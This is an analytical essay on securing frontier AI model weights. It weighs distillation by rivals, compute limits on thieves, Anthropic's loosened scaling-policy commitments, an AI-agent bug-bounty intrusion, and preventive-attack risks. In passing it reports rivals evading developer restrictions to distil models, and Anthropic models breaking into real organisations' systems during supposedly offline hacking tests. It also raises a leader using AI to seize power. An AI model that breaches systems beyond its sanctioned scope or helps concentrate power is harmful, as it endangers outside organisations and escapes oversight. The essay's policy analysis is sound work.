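With these invented numbers, the critics are nearly right that guarding the weights is pointless if anyone can use the model from the first day, but they are wrong if the model stays inside the company. Leaked methods reduce the benefit of guarding an internal model but don't eliminate it, because the rival still has to train its own.

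The same distinction applies to using a model for research. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its training systems and study new model architectures, as well as to produce text for distillation. A rival can get this kind of help from any public model if it can evade the developer's restrictions. But if the developer keeps an automated AI researcher to itself, the rival cannot use it without breaking in or stealing it.

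So far, copiers seem to have targeted the models they can reach most easily. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. It also reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the model's safeguards made the results worse, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another company's model.

However, even limited access could let a rival collect enough outputs to distil a model. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview in April could send it requests for about two weeks. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens were enough to distil R1, which would be 160,000 to 400,000 exchanges of the length Lambert assumes. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly three million exchanges a day, a rival could collect that many in about three hours or less. That much use from a single stolen key should be easy to notice, but a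 developer that shares a model with selected customers has to monitor how much they use it as well as guard the weights.

Some of an unreleased model's abilities may also reach rivals through the developer's own products. Lambert says frontier developers use internal models to generate training data for the models they sell. A rival that copies the public model then gets some of the internal model's abilities, but only indirectly and after the public model's release.

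Keeping a model private may also slow the spread of ideas. Epoch AI suggests that rivals work harder to reproduce a breakthrough once someone has shown it is possible, just as more runners broke the four-minute mile after Roger Bannister did. A developer that never announces its model gives rivals less encouragement, unless its staff tell reporters what the model can do.

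## What would a rival gain from a stolen model, and what are a few months worth?

A model needs chips to run, so two countries with the same model can get very different amounts of work out of it. Some critics of delay conclude that compute will decide the contest. They argue that if the thief has far fewer chips than the developer, a theft matters less than it seems to, and delaying it by a few months matters even less.

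### Chips as the limit on a thief

A similar gap already exists between developers and their customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a rough estimate by the researcher Peter Wildeford that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does, so they can do much more even with the same model. The gap between the United States and China is much smaller. According to the figures in the previous sections, China has received about a seventh as much AI computing capacity since 2022.

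How much this limits a thief depends on how developers use their compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that securing weights becomes somewhat less important if developers improve their models mainly by using more compute on each task. A thief would then need the extra compute too. If a model needs a hundred times as much compute per task, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks.

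Developers can also spend that compute on reinforcement learning, which puts the benefits in the weights. A thief then gets them without spending the compute. Developers have been doing a lot of reinforcement learning, so Ord's argument probably weakens the case for guarding weights only a little.

### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt made the best-known version of the argument about compute in early 2025, after DeepSeek's success had persuaded some people that China was catching up. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he wrote that he had never expected the gap in models to last. He thought that if very capable AI arrived soon, American developers would still have inadequate security, and China would probably steal their models and methods. He also thought the United States would do the same if Chinese companies were ahead and kept their models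 private.

His forecast has three stages.

| What the model can do | Security he expects | Would a rival steal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up AI researchers' work tenfold | SL3 or lower | Easily, if it wanted to |
| Outdo top experts at virtually all work done on a computer | SL4 or lower | Probably |
| Greatly outdo people at almost everything | Better, partly because AI helps to build it | Probably not, even if it made an unprecedented effort |

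The rival might not try very hard at the first stage, because its leaders might not yet treat AI as a top priority. By the second stage, they would be more aware of the stakes.

If this forecast is right, both sides will have models that can fully replace human experts. Greenblatt expects the remaining differences between the sides to come from compute, the time the thief needs to adapt a stolen model, and how well each side uses what it has. He thinks compute will matter most, because the models can help with the other two. He therefore wants export controls to cover the chips that run models. Controls that only hamper large training runs would do little against a thief who already has a trained model.

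Adapting to a stolen model could still take a while. Greenblatt defines these stages in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He measures a model's effect on research after its users have had a reasonable time to integrate it into their work, and gives six months as an example. If a thief needed all six months and could build an equivalent model in seven, the theft would save it only one month. But China's developers already have experience with similar models, which Greenblatt expects to shorten the process.

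He still thinks small security improvements are important and wants very strong security before anyone builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Suppose China steals a model that speeds up research tenfold, and the US government secures the developer against theft soon afterwards. Later models are safe, but the United States has less room to slow down because it has to stay ahead of a rival whose research has accelerated.

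The forecast about security has held up fairly well, since developers in 2026 are broadly at SL3. The forecast about theft is harder to check, because no state has publicly admitted to a theft. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, are a little less pessimistic. They think that if a developer soon trained a model able to replace all its human researchers, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and might be able to steal the weights. A thief with only the recipe would still have to train the model, so a shortage of chips would hold it back even more than a thief with the weights.

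The outcome of a conflict also depends on more than compute. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked who would win if two countries had the same superintelligence, but one had ten times the compute and the other had five times as many drones. Nobody knows the answer. The argument that compute is decisive is strongest when the contest is about AI research.

### What a thief can still gain

Sella Nevo of RAND was asked in 2024 whether a stolen model would lose its value once the developer produced a better one. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he agreed that this mattered for competition between countries but thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

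An estimate of "years" now looks too long for a released model, since open-weight models are only three to seven months behind the frontier. The estimate is more plausible for an unreleased model.

Nevo was more worried about misuse. A model that can help someone do something terrible remains dangerous after a better one appears, so the thief's rank in a race hardly matters. A shortage of chips is also less of an obstacle to misuse. At the price Nevo gives for running a large model, a billion tokens would cost under $5,000. A group seeking instructions for making a biological weapon would no longer need the model once it had them, whereas a thief using the model for mass surveillance would have to keep processing new data.

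In the race itself, the most valuable target is probably the kind Banerjee described, an unreleased model that speeds up research. Such models are becoming realistic. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies.

A thief with fewer chips would get a smaller speed-up than the developer, because it could run fewer copies of the model and test fewer of their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model that helps to show how much less. It treats researchers' labour and the compute for experiments as equally important:

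speed of finding better methods = √(labour × compute for experiments)

Suppose a rival has as many human researchers as the leader but a fifth of the compute. The new model raises the leader's labour from 1 to 10. If the rival steals the model, it can run only a fifth as many copies, so assume its labour rises by a fifth as much, from 1 to 2.8.

| | Labour | Compute | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader using the model | 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
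| Rival without the model | 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Rival using a stolen copy | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

The theft makes the rival's research about two-thirds faster, which is a large benefit, but the same model makes the leader's research more than three times as fast as it was. With the stolen copy, the rival works at about a quarter of the leader's speed, compared with a seventh without it. On these assumptions, the leapfrogging that Banerjee suggests would be very unlikely unless the leader slowed down.

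### A race with a fifth of the compute

The leader might want to slow down, though, and a theft could make it afraid to. A scenario from an online debate among AI safety researchers quantifies this fear.

A leading company or country has a model that can automate 90% of AI research. At full speed, it needs four months to train a much better model and another four to train a superintelligence. Its rival has a fifth of the compute, so each step would take the rival 20 months. If the rival stole the starting model on the first day, it would reach superintelligence after 40 months, compared with eight for the leader.

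But neither side knows these figures. In the scenario, the leader needs eight months to reach superintelligence and fears that a rival with the stolen model could get there in as few as five, so it can't be sure of finishing first even if it does no safety work. Each side is terrified of what the other would do with a superintelligence, and neither can verify the other's promise to slow down.

Now suppose the leader's security holds. The rival must first build its own equivalent of the starting model, which the leader thinks will take 12 to 24 months. Taking the lower figure, the leader can count on 17 months (12 + 5). It still needs only eight months at full speed, so it could put a little over half of its compute into safety research and finish in time. It would also have 17 months to negotiate instead of five.

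A defence that only delays the theft falls between these two cases. For delays of up to 12 months, the leader can count on the delay plus five months.

| Delay to the theft | Time the leader can count on | Share of compute it can spare for safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | None, and it may lose |
| 3 months | 8 months | None |
| 6 months | 11 months | 27% |
| 9 months | 14 months | 43% |
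| 12 months or more | 17 months | 53% |

In this scenario, a three-month delay means the leader no longer has to fear losing if it moves at full speed, but it has no time for caution. It can slow down only if the delay is longer. Critics are right here that a short delay does little for safety, but a delay of nine months or a year would improve it a great deal.

### Which assumptions matter most?

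The five-month figure is the weakest number in the scenario. It began as the leader's lowest estimate for one step, but the scenario uses it for both steps combined. Two steps at that speed would take ten months. The leader would have two months to spare even after an immediate theft, and 14 months if its security held.

Even ten months would be surprisingly fast. With a fifth of the leader's compute, the rival would have to make eight times as much progress per chip each month to do in five months what takes the leader eight. To do it in ten, it would need four times as much. That would take much better methods or a large hidden supply of chips. Research that turned out easier than expected wouldn't be enough, because it would help the leader too.

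The leader's fear is probably exaggerated, but it can still do harm, because a government that believed it had a 10% chance of losing everything might race. Good intelligence about the rival's chips could reduce this fear without any change in security.

The scenario also assumes that a rival with less compute would need at least a year to match the starting model. Open-weight models trail public ones by only three to seven months. With a three-month lag, even perfect security would give the leader only eight months and no time for caution. With a seven-month lag, it would have 12 months and could spare a third of its compute. A year is more plausible for a model that the leader never releases, particularly if the rival is short of chips.

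A third assumption is that a rival with a fifth of the compute works at a fifth of the speed. Research might slow down less than that, because some work is hard to divide among more chips. If speed depended on the square root of compute, the rival would need about nine months for each step and 18 in total. The leader would still be ahead after a theft, but by ten months instead of 32, and it would have more reason to worry about a rival that was better than expected.

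The scenario understates the value of security in one respect. The 12 months and the five months are both low estimates, each with about a one in ten chance of being too high. It's less likely that both are too high than that one is, so their total of 17 months is a more cautious figure than the five months the leader can count on after an immediate theft. If the leader accepted the same risk in both cases, it could plan on more than 17 months when its security held.

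All of this would help only if the leader used the time well. The scenario relies on the public knowing what the leader has built and pressing it to negotiate and share power. If the leader worked in secret, it might use the extra months to seize power.

### How much is AI speeding up research?

The faster research goes, the more progress is made each month. The most detailed evidence about current speeds is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining Anthropic's data on its released and unreleased models, computing and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

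Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. This is consistent with taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble the rest of research. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

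Public data show less acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models. By August, Epoch AI had seen no recent speed-up in public models. These results may be compatible with METR's. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic uses internally.

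Another clue is that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as useful per line as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

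### Has Greenblatt's first stage arrived?

Overall progress speeds up by less than researchers' work does, because part of it comes from adding chips, which AI research does little to speed up in the short run. Cotra estimates that a developer must find better methods two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Experiments also need compute, so she squares that figure and estimates that labour must increase about four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate for today to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

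If she is right, Anthropic already has the kind of model that Greenblatt expected a determined state to steal easily. His own method gives a lower answer. He assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from better methods, which leads to

overall speed-up = 1 + 0.4 × (m − 1) × (1 − b)

where m is the speed-up in labour and b is the share of the benefit lost because compute is short. With b between 25% and 50%, a doubling of overall progress requires labour to be only about four to six times as fast. That would put Anthropic partway to his first stage. The difference arises largely because Cotra adds more for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

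Either way, the acceleration has come sooner than Greenblatt expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### What each month of delay costs the thief

If a stolen model would make a rival's research r times as fast as its ordinary pace without AI, and the rival's existing AI tools already make it e times as fast, the rival loses r − e months of ordinary-pace research for each month it goes without the stolen model, until it builds an equivalent one. The table below starts with the case where the rival has no useful AI tools of its own (so e is 1) and could use a stolen model as well as the developer does.

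| Stolen model | Speed-up | Research lost per month of delay | Research lost over three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in late 2026 | 1.7 times | 0.7 months | 2 months |
| Speeds up researchers' work tenfold | 3.2 times | 2.2 months | 7 months |
| Outdoes top experts | 15 times | 14 months | 42 months |

The 3.2 is Greenblatt's estimate. The 15 comes from rough calculations he has seen, and he considers the effect of such a model very unclear. But the table shows why a three-month delay could be a nuisance to a thief today and a serious loss later.

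A real rival would lose less, because Chinese researchers already use their own models, and some use American ones despite the restrictions. If those tools made their research 1.4 times as fast, they would lose 0.3 months of ordinary research, instead of 0.7, for each month without Anthropic's best model. A chip shortage would reduce the loss further, since they would get less from the stolen model. Even so, if they got only a tenth of the extra speed from a model that outdid top experts, they would lose 1.4 months of ordinary research for each month of delay.

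The argument about compute is weakest here. A thief with fewer chips gets less from any one model, but a good enough stolen model could still be worth more than anything the thief could build with those chips. The model may also help the thief use the chips more efficiently.

Faster research makes a month's lead more valuable, but it makes a month's delay less useful for some of the other things that delay is meant to allow time for. If AI research becomes 15 times as fast, diplomacy won't speed up to match, and building a secure data centre will still take time. Both sides' models would change much more during a month of talks than they do now.

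The most valuable months could come soon. Lifland and colleagues expect that a model able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown. Anthropic aims to finish its security programme in July of that year.

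## Does partial security make developers and governments complacent?

Some critics of delay think better security changes how the developer behaves, an effect the calculations so far leave out. Partial security could be worse than none, because a developer that has just finished an expensive security programme may feel free to build something more dangerous, and a government that hears about the programme may stop worrying.

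This objection combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that people take more risks when they feel better protected, which economists call risk compensation. For example, an AI developer might train a more dangerous model, or keep one it would otherwise have deleted, because it had declared that it met a security level.

Partial security could also lead people to overestimate how safe they are. A developer might assume that a defence against criminals would stop a spy agency, or count a security standard as met before anyone had seriously tried to break in.

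The last objection is that visible partial security removes the pressure for full security. Legislators who hear that a company has reached SL3 on RAND's scale might see no need to help it reach SL5, and the company's board might spend the money on something else.

### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit?

The expected harm from theft is the chance of a theft multiplied by the harm the stolen model would do. If security halves that chance and the developer then builds a model that would do twice as much harm, the expected harm is the same as before. The figures below are invented.

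| Attacker | Chance of theft before | Chance of theft after | Increase in danger that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 40% | 4% | 10 times |
| State, routine operation | 80% | 60% | 1.3 times |
| State, top-priority operation | 95% | 90% | 1.06 times |

The less a security measure slows an attacker, the less carelessness it takes to cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore strongest against partial measures meant to slow the most capable states, which are the measures supporters of delay usually have in mind. But only the extra danger that comes from feeling safer counts against these measures. If the developer would have built the next model anyway, the security is still a gain.

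False confidence makes this worse. Suppose a developer gains 20 units from building a model, and a theft would cause 100 units of harm. Without special security, the chance of theft is 60%, so the developer expects 60 units of harm and doesn't build the model. A security programme then lowers the chance to 40%, but the developer believes it is 10% and builds the model. The expected harm is now 40 units, which leaves a net loss of 20. If the developer had known the real figure, it would still have refused to build the model, and the programme would not have led to this loss.

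This example assumes that the developer cares about all of the harm. Much of it would fall on other people, so even a well-informed developer might take more risk than those people would like.

### Evidence from drivers, cyclists and office workers

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea of risk compensation famous by studying the safety devices that US law began to require in cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman found that drivers' behaviour had cancelled out virtually all of this benefit. His figures over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths, though his comparison between states did not show this pattern.

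Later studies have mostly found less risk compensation. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved fewer lives than US regulators had assumed, but found no significant evidence that they made people drive carelessly. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies of cyclists, of which 18 did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. Many of these studies could not rule out that cautious people are more likely to wear helmets.

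A trial with Munich taxis came closer to Peltzman's result. Over three years, taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than taxis in the same fleet without them. Observers, who rode as passengers and did not know which taxis had anti-lock brakes, noticed riskier driving in those that did.

Hedlund's review *Risky business* (2000) helps explain why the results differ. He concluded that people compensate when they notice a safety measure, when it affects them, when they have something to gain from taking more risk, and when they are free to do so. Better brakes, for example, let a taxi driver finish a trip sooner, while a seat belt offers a driver little except safety.

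Frontier developers meet all four conditions. They announce their security levels, their staff feel the inconvenience every day, a more capable model brings in more money, and few laws stop them from building one. That is a reason to expect some compensation, but we can't infer from it how much. Companies also make these decisions in committees over months, while a driver often decides in a second.

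There is less research on security inside companies. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent fake phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Some employees who fell for an email then saw a training page. The training did not make them more resistant and may have made them more likely to fall for later emails. One explanation in the study is that the page gave employees a false sense of security, because they thought the company was looking after them. However, the study covers employees reading email, not executives deciding what to build. No published study appears to compare the risks an AI developer took before and after it improved its security.

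### Which attackers the standards leave out

Without such a study, the best evidence is in the developers' own documents. Most of it concerns Anthropic, which keeps a dated public log of changes to its safety policy.

Under the version of the policy in force in May 2025, a more capable model required stronger protection. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that if a model reached a certain threshold of dangerous ability, or if the company could not yet show that it was well below the threshold, Anthropic had to apply a higher AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 covered both how people could use a model and how well Anthropic guarded its weights. (These levels are Anthropic's own and do not match RAND's.)

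According to Anthropic's log (2026), the ASL-3 security standard never covered theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. From 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The company's August 2026 risk report, described earlier, made much the same exclusions.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

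| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Security it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse | Roughly SL4 |
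| Automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI | Research projects on much stronger security, and full logs of AI development | Roughly SL4 |

Even the recommendation in the last row may be too weak for its purpose. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights would not add much to the catastrophic harm that even users backed by top-tier states could do. But SL4 is not meant to stop a state that makes the theft a top priority. The policy does allow for stricter security if the likely attackers make it necessary.

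That row may already apply. Anthropic counts a model as having reached the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. METR's central estimate from the previous section would meet both conditions, although its range is wide and its baseline may differ from the policy's. Still, Anthropic may be reaching this level of capability with security about one level below what it recommends.

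### What happened when the deadlines came

Anthropic changed its definition of sophisticated insiders eight days before announcing that it had activated ASL-3. It described the edit as minor. Critics replied that the change weakened the standard just before the company had to meet it, and that outsiders could not tell how many employees had enough access to fall under the exclusion. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard.

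A critic quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong discussion of the October 2024 version, had made a similar complaint earlier. The critic pointed out that the original policy had promised a fuller list of the security measures Anthropic had put in place, to follow RAND's report on model weights. RAND published the report that May, but the list never appeared. In October, Anthropic published a long list of controls, including temporary access to weights that a colleague must approve, and fake weights to lure intruders. Anthropic called these descriptions of its plans non-binding, and outsiders could learn from them only part of what it had already done.

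The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic had called the old version a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause. The new version keeps firm plans for what Anthropic thinks it can do alone and turns the rest into recommendations. Its security roadmap sets public goals that are "not hard commitments".

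People disagree about how firm the old promises were. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky notes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic's employees told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

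So Anthropic has loosened its commitments at least twice as they were about to become demanding. This does not quite fit risk compensation, because the company did not claim to be safe enough to relax. Anthropic (2026) explained the February rewrite by saying that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the stricter requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It also feared that if careful developers paused, careless ones would determine the pace of development.

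OpenAI also made its promises depend on competitors. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition explains these clauses better than complacency does, although a critic could fairly reply that the result is the same.

### Did release decisions depend on security?

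Anthropic's ASL-3 standards constrained the release of Claude Opus 4, at least formally. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes it as the first model the company released under those standards. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold that required them, so its own policy allowed the release only after it declared the standards met.

A policy of this kind allows more dangerous models in exchange for better protection. That is reasonable if the protection improves at least as much as the danger increases, and if it covers the attackers likely to want the model. Anthropic designed ASL-3 with weapons made by individuals and small groups in mind, so it made sense to concentrate on thieves without state backing. But states were also interested in Opus 4, and the standard did little to show that its weights were safe from them.

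Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have held Opus 4 back if it had missed the standard. The company might have changed the policy instead. There is some evidence of caution, since it began putting ASL-3 in place while its best model still did not need it. The documents show which conditions a company set and when it changed them, but not what it would have done without them.

Under its current policy, Anthropic makes a promise that applies if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In that case, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a theft could end the obligation just as a less careful owner acquired the model. For Anthropic, at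 least, secure weights would support caution rather than undermine it.

### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026, outsiders got an unusual look at how well Anthropic's defences hold up. Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up founded by former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, took part in Anthropic's programme that rewards people for finding security flaws. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, summarises a draft of Cathedral's report that the Washington Post had seen. According to the draft, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into internal systems through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

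Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It denied that they had reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also noted that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to breach Anthropic's own software, so the 12-hour figure leaves out part of the effort.

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the same draft, gives a fuller account. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

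Both sides had an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells cybersecurity tools to the government and to companies, so an alarming result is good advertising, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic benefits if the breach sounds small. The most useful judgement may come from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, connecting outside software to a company's systems is risky for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed the risk better.

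Anthropic had said that it could keep criminals and corporate spies away from its weights, and the break-in doesn't disprove this, because Cathedral didn't get to them. The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software suggest that some of its defences work, and a developer needs quick detection to stop an intruder from staying for months.

The intrusion is more awkward for the company in two other respects. The company's policy recommends central control of third-party applications as a precaution against even opportunistic theft of weights, and Cathedral got in through third-party applications. The intruders could also read Slack messages about advanced models, which may give away research methods and could help a spy work out which employees have access to the weights. A developer that thinks only about the weights might consider itself secure while losing much of the sensitive information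 related to them.

Three months earlier, another case had been closer to simple false confidence. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests on machines that were supposed to be offline. According to The Record, Anthropic found that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests, had left the machines open to the internet. The test machines did not store weights, but SL5 depends on isolated networks, and two specialist companies were wrong about whether this one was isolated.

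Two incidents are too few to show how often developers overrate their security. A developer could measure this with little effort by asking its security staff and executives, before each simulated attack, how far they expect the attackers to get, and then comparing the answers with the result. No developer is known to have published such a comparison.

### Do half-measures take away the pressure for more?

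Experiments on climate policy suggest that partial measures can weaken support for stronger ones. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments in which some participants could choose a carbon tax and also a mild measure, enrolling households in green energy by default. Offering the mild measure reduced support for the tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

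That result favours developers who are frank about their limits. Anthropic says that it cannot stop the most capable attackers, and it has promised to report the gaps between its security and the security it recommends. A legislator who reads these statements has little excuse for thinking the problem is solved, but one who hears only that a company has "activated" a new safety level may think it is. The Cipher Brief reports that some experts think today's commercial products and best practices cannot defend any internet-connected system against a state, even if a developer meets its security requirements.

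The political record is mixed. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that make developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In that case, a voluntary half-measure led to legal requirements, the opposite of what the objection predicts. However, Anthropic describes these laws as requiring developers to publish a framework, which does not by itself force them to reach SL4 or SL5.

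Anthropic also complains that governments have acted slowly, but it blames their focus on competition and growth. There is no good evidence that officials held back because developers had reassured them. Bad news does seem to get their attention. According to 凤凰网, Cathedral's report circulated inside the Trump administration, and an unnamed senior official was shocked by how little time the break-in had taken.

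### Early measures as a foundation

Supporters of partial security reply that a developer has to pass through the lower levels to reach the higher ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that developers could meaningfully improve their protection of research methods at each of five security levels. The measures also build on each other. A company divides its information and staff into separate compartments at the second level, and makes the divisions stricter at each level after that. Anthropic found that its policy had led it to develop stronger safeguards, and that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. Its main example, though, is software that blocks dangerous requests, which does not protect weights from theft.

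Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers who may eventually need the highest level of protection to start planning now for the slowest parts, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers. A developer could finish everything on its SL3 list without having begun any of these. Whether it has started them is therefore one sign of whether its partial security is a step toward the highest level or a substitute for it.

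### The belief that theft is inevitable

Pessimism can produce inaction too. If a state will get the weights no matter what a developer does, there seems little point in spending money and slowing down research to try to stop it. Executives who don't want to pay for security may find this argument convenient.

RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" has already had some influence. Anthropic cited it when explaining why it was giving up its stricter commitments, and also quoted RAND's statement that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. The same facts could have supported a promise to stop at a certain level of capability until the government provided that help. Anthropic chose not to make that promise because it thought its competitors would carry on.

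In this one documented case, the belief that security was too hard did more to loosen a commitment than any feeling of safety did. Anthropic kept working on security, however, and by April 2026 it had launched its planned research projects on unconventional ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers.

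## Could closing off theft push a rival towards sabotage or attack?

The objections so far hold that delaying theft gains too little. Another is that security good enough to block theft could provoke sabotage or attack. A state that can copy its rival's AI may be willing to come second, because it will soon have the same model. If better security takes that option away, the state may try to stop its rival by other means while it still can.

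One version of this argument, from an online discussion among AI safety researchers, compares secure weights to a missile shield. Nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other partly because the victim could strike back. If one of them is a year away from finishing a shield that would stop the other's missiles, the other has a reason to strike before the shield is ready, because afterwards it could no longer retaliate.

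China might likewise fear what the United States would do with a very powerful AI that China could not get. Americans would probably feel the same if the leading developers were Chinese. The faster the American developers pulled ahead, the more rashly China might respond. If China could easily copy their models, the pressure to respond would build more slowly.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

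Political scientists call this a preventive attack, meaning one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. War harms both sides so much that they should prefer almost any deal. Robert Powell and others explain their failure to reach one as a problem of commitment. The rising state can sincerely promise to respect its neighbour's interests, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, and the neighbour knows this in advance. The two can therefore fight even if neither misunderstands the other.

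*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for the possibility that the United States would use an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that feared being trampled might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

American promises would probably not help much. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would still bind it once it had such an advantage. He suggests that the United States could instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule, but he doubts that the country would constrain itself in this way.

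The danger also depends on how suddenly the advantage would arrive. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, compares gradual and abrupt arrival. If the benefits of AI appear gradually, the lagging state loses by attacking and can tolerate the result of not attacking. If they appear abruptly, it has a stronger reason to strike first. The paper adds that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond in some other way. Being able to steal the leader's model could lead it to believe this.

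### When would closing off theft cause an attack?

An invented example shows when the missile-shield argument works. Suppose that losing the contest would do a rival 100 units of harm, and that attacking would do it 20 units of harm but certainly prevent the loss. The rival should attack if its chance of losing would otherwise be greater than 0.2. If the chance is 0.3, the expected harm from waiting is 30 units, so it attacks. If the chance is 0.1, the expected harm is only 10 units, so it holds back.

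Better security leads to an attack only if it moves the rival's chance of losing from below 0.2 to above it.

| Chance of losing if it can steal the model | Chance of losing if it cannot | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | Holds back either way |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Attacks only if it cannot steal |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Attacks either way |

Security that only makes theft less certain is less provocative than security that rules it out. The rival whose chance of losing is 0.1 with a copy and 0.3 without one still holds back as long as it thinks it is more likely than not to get a copy in time.

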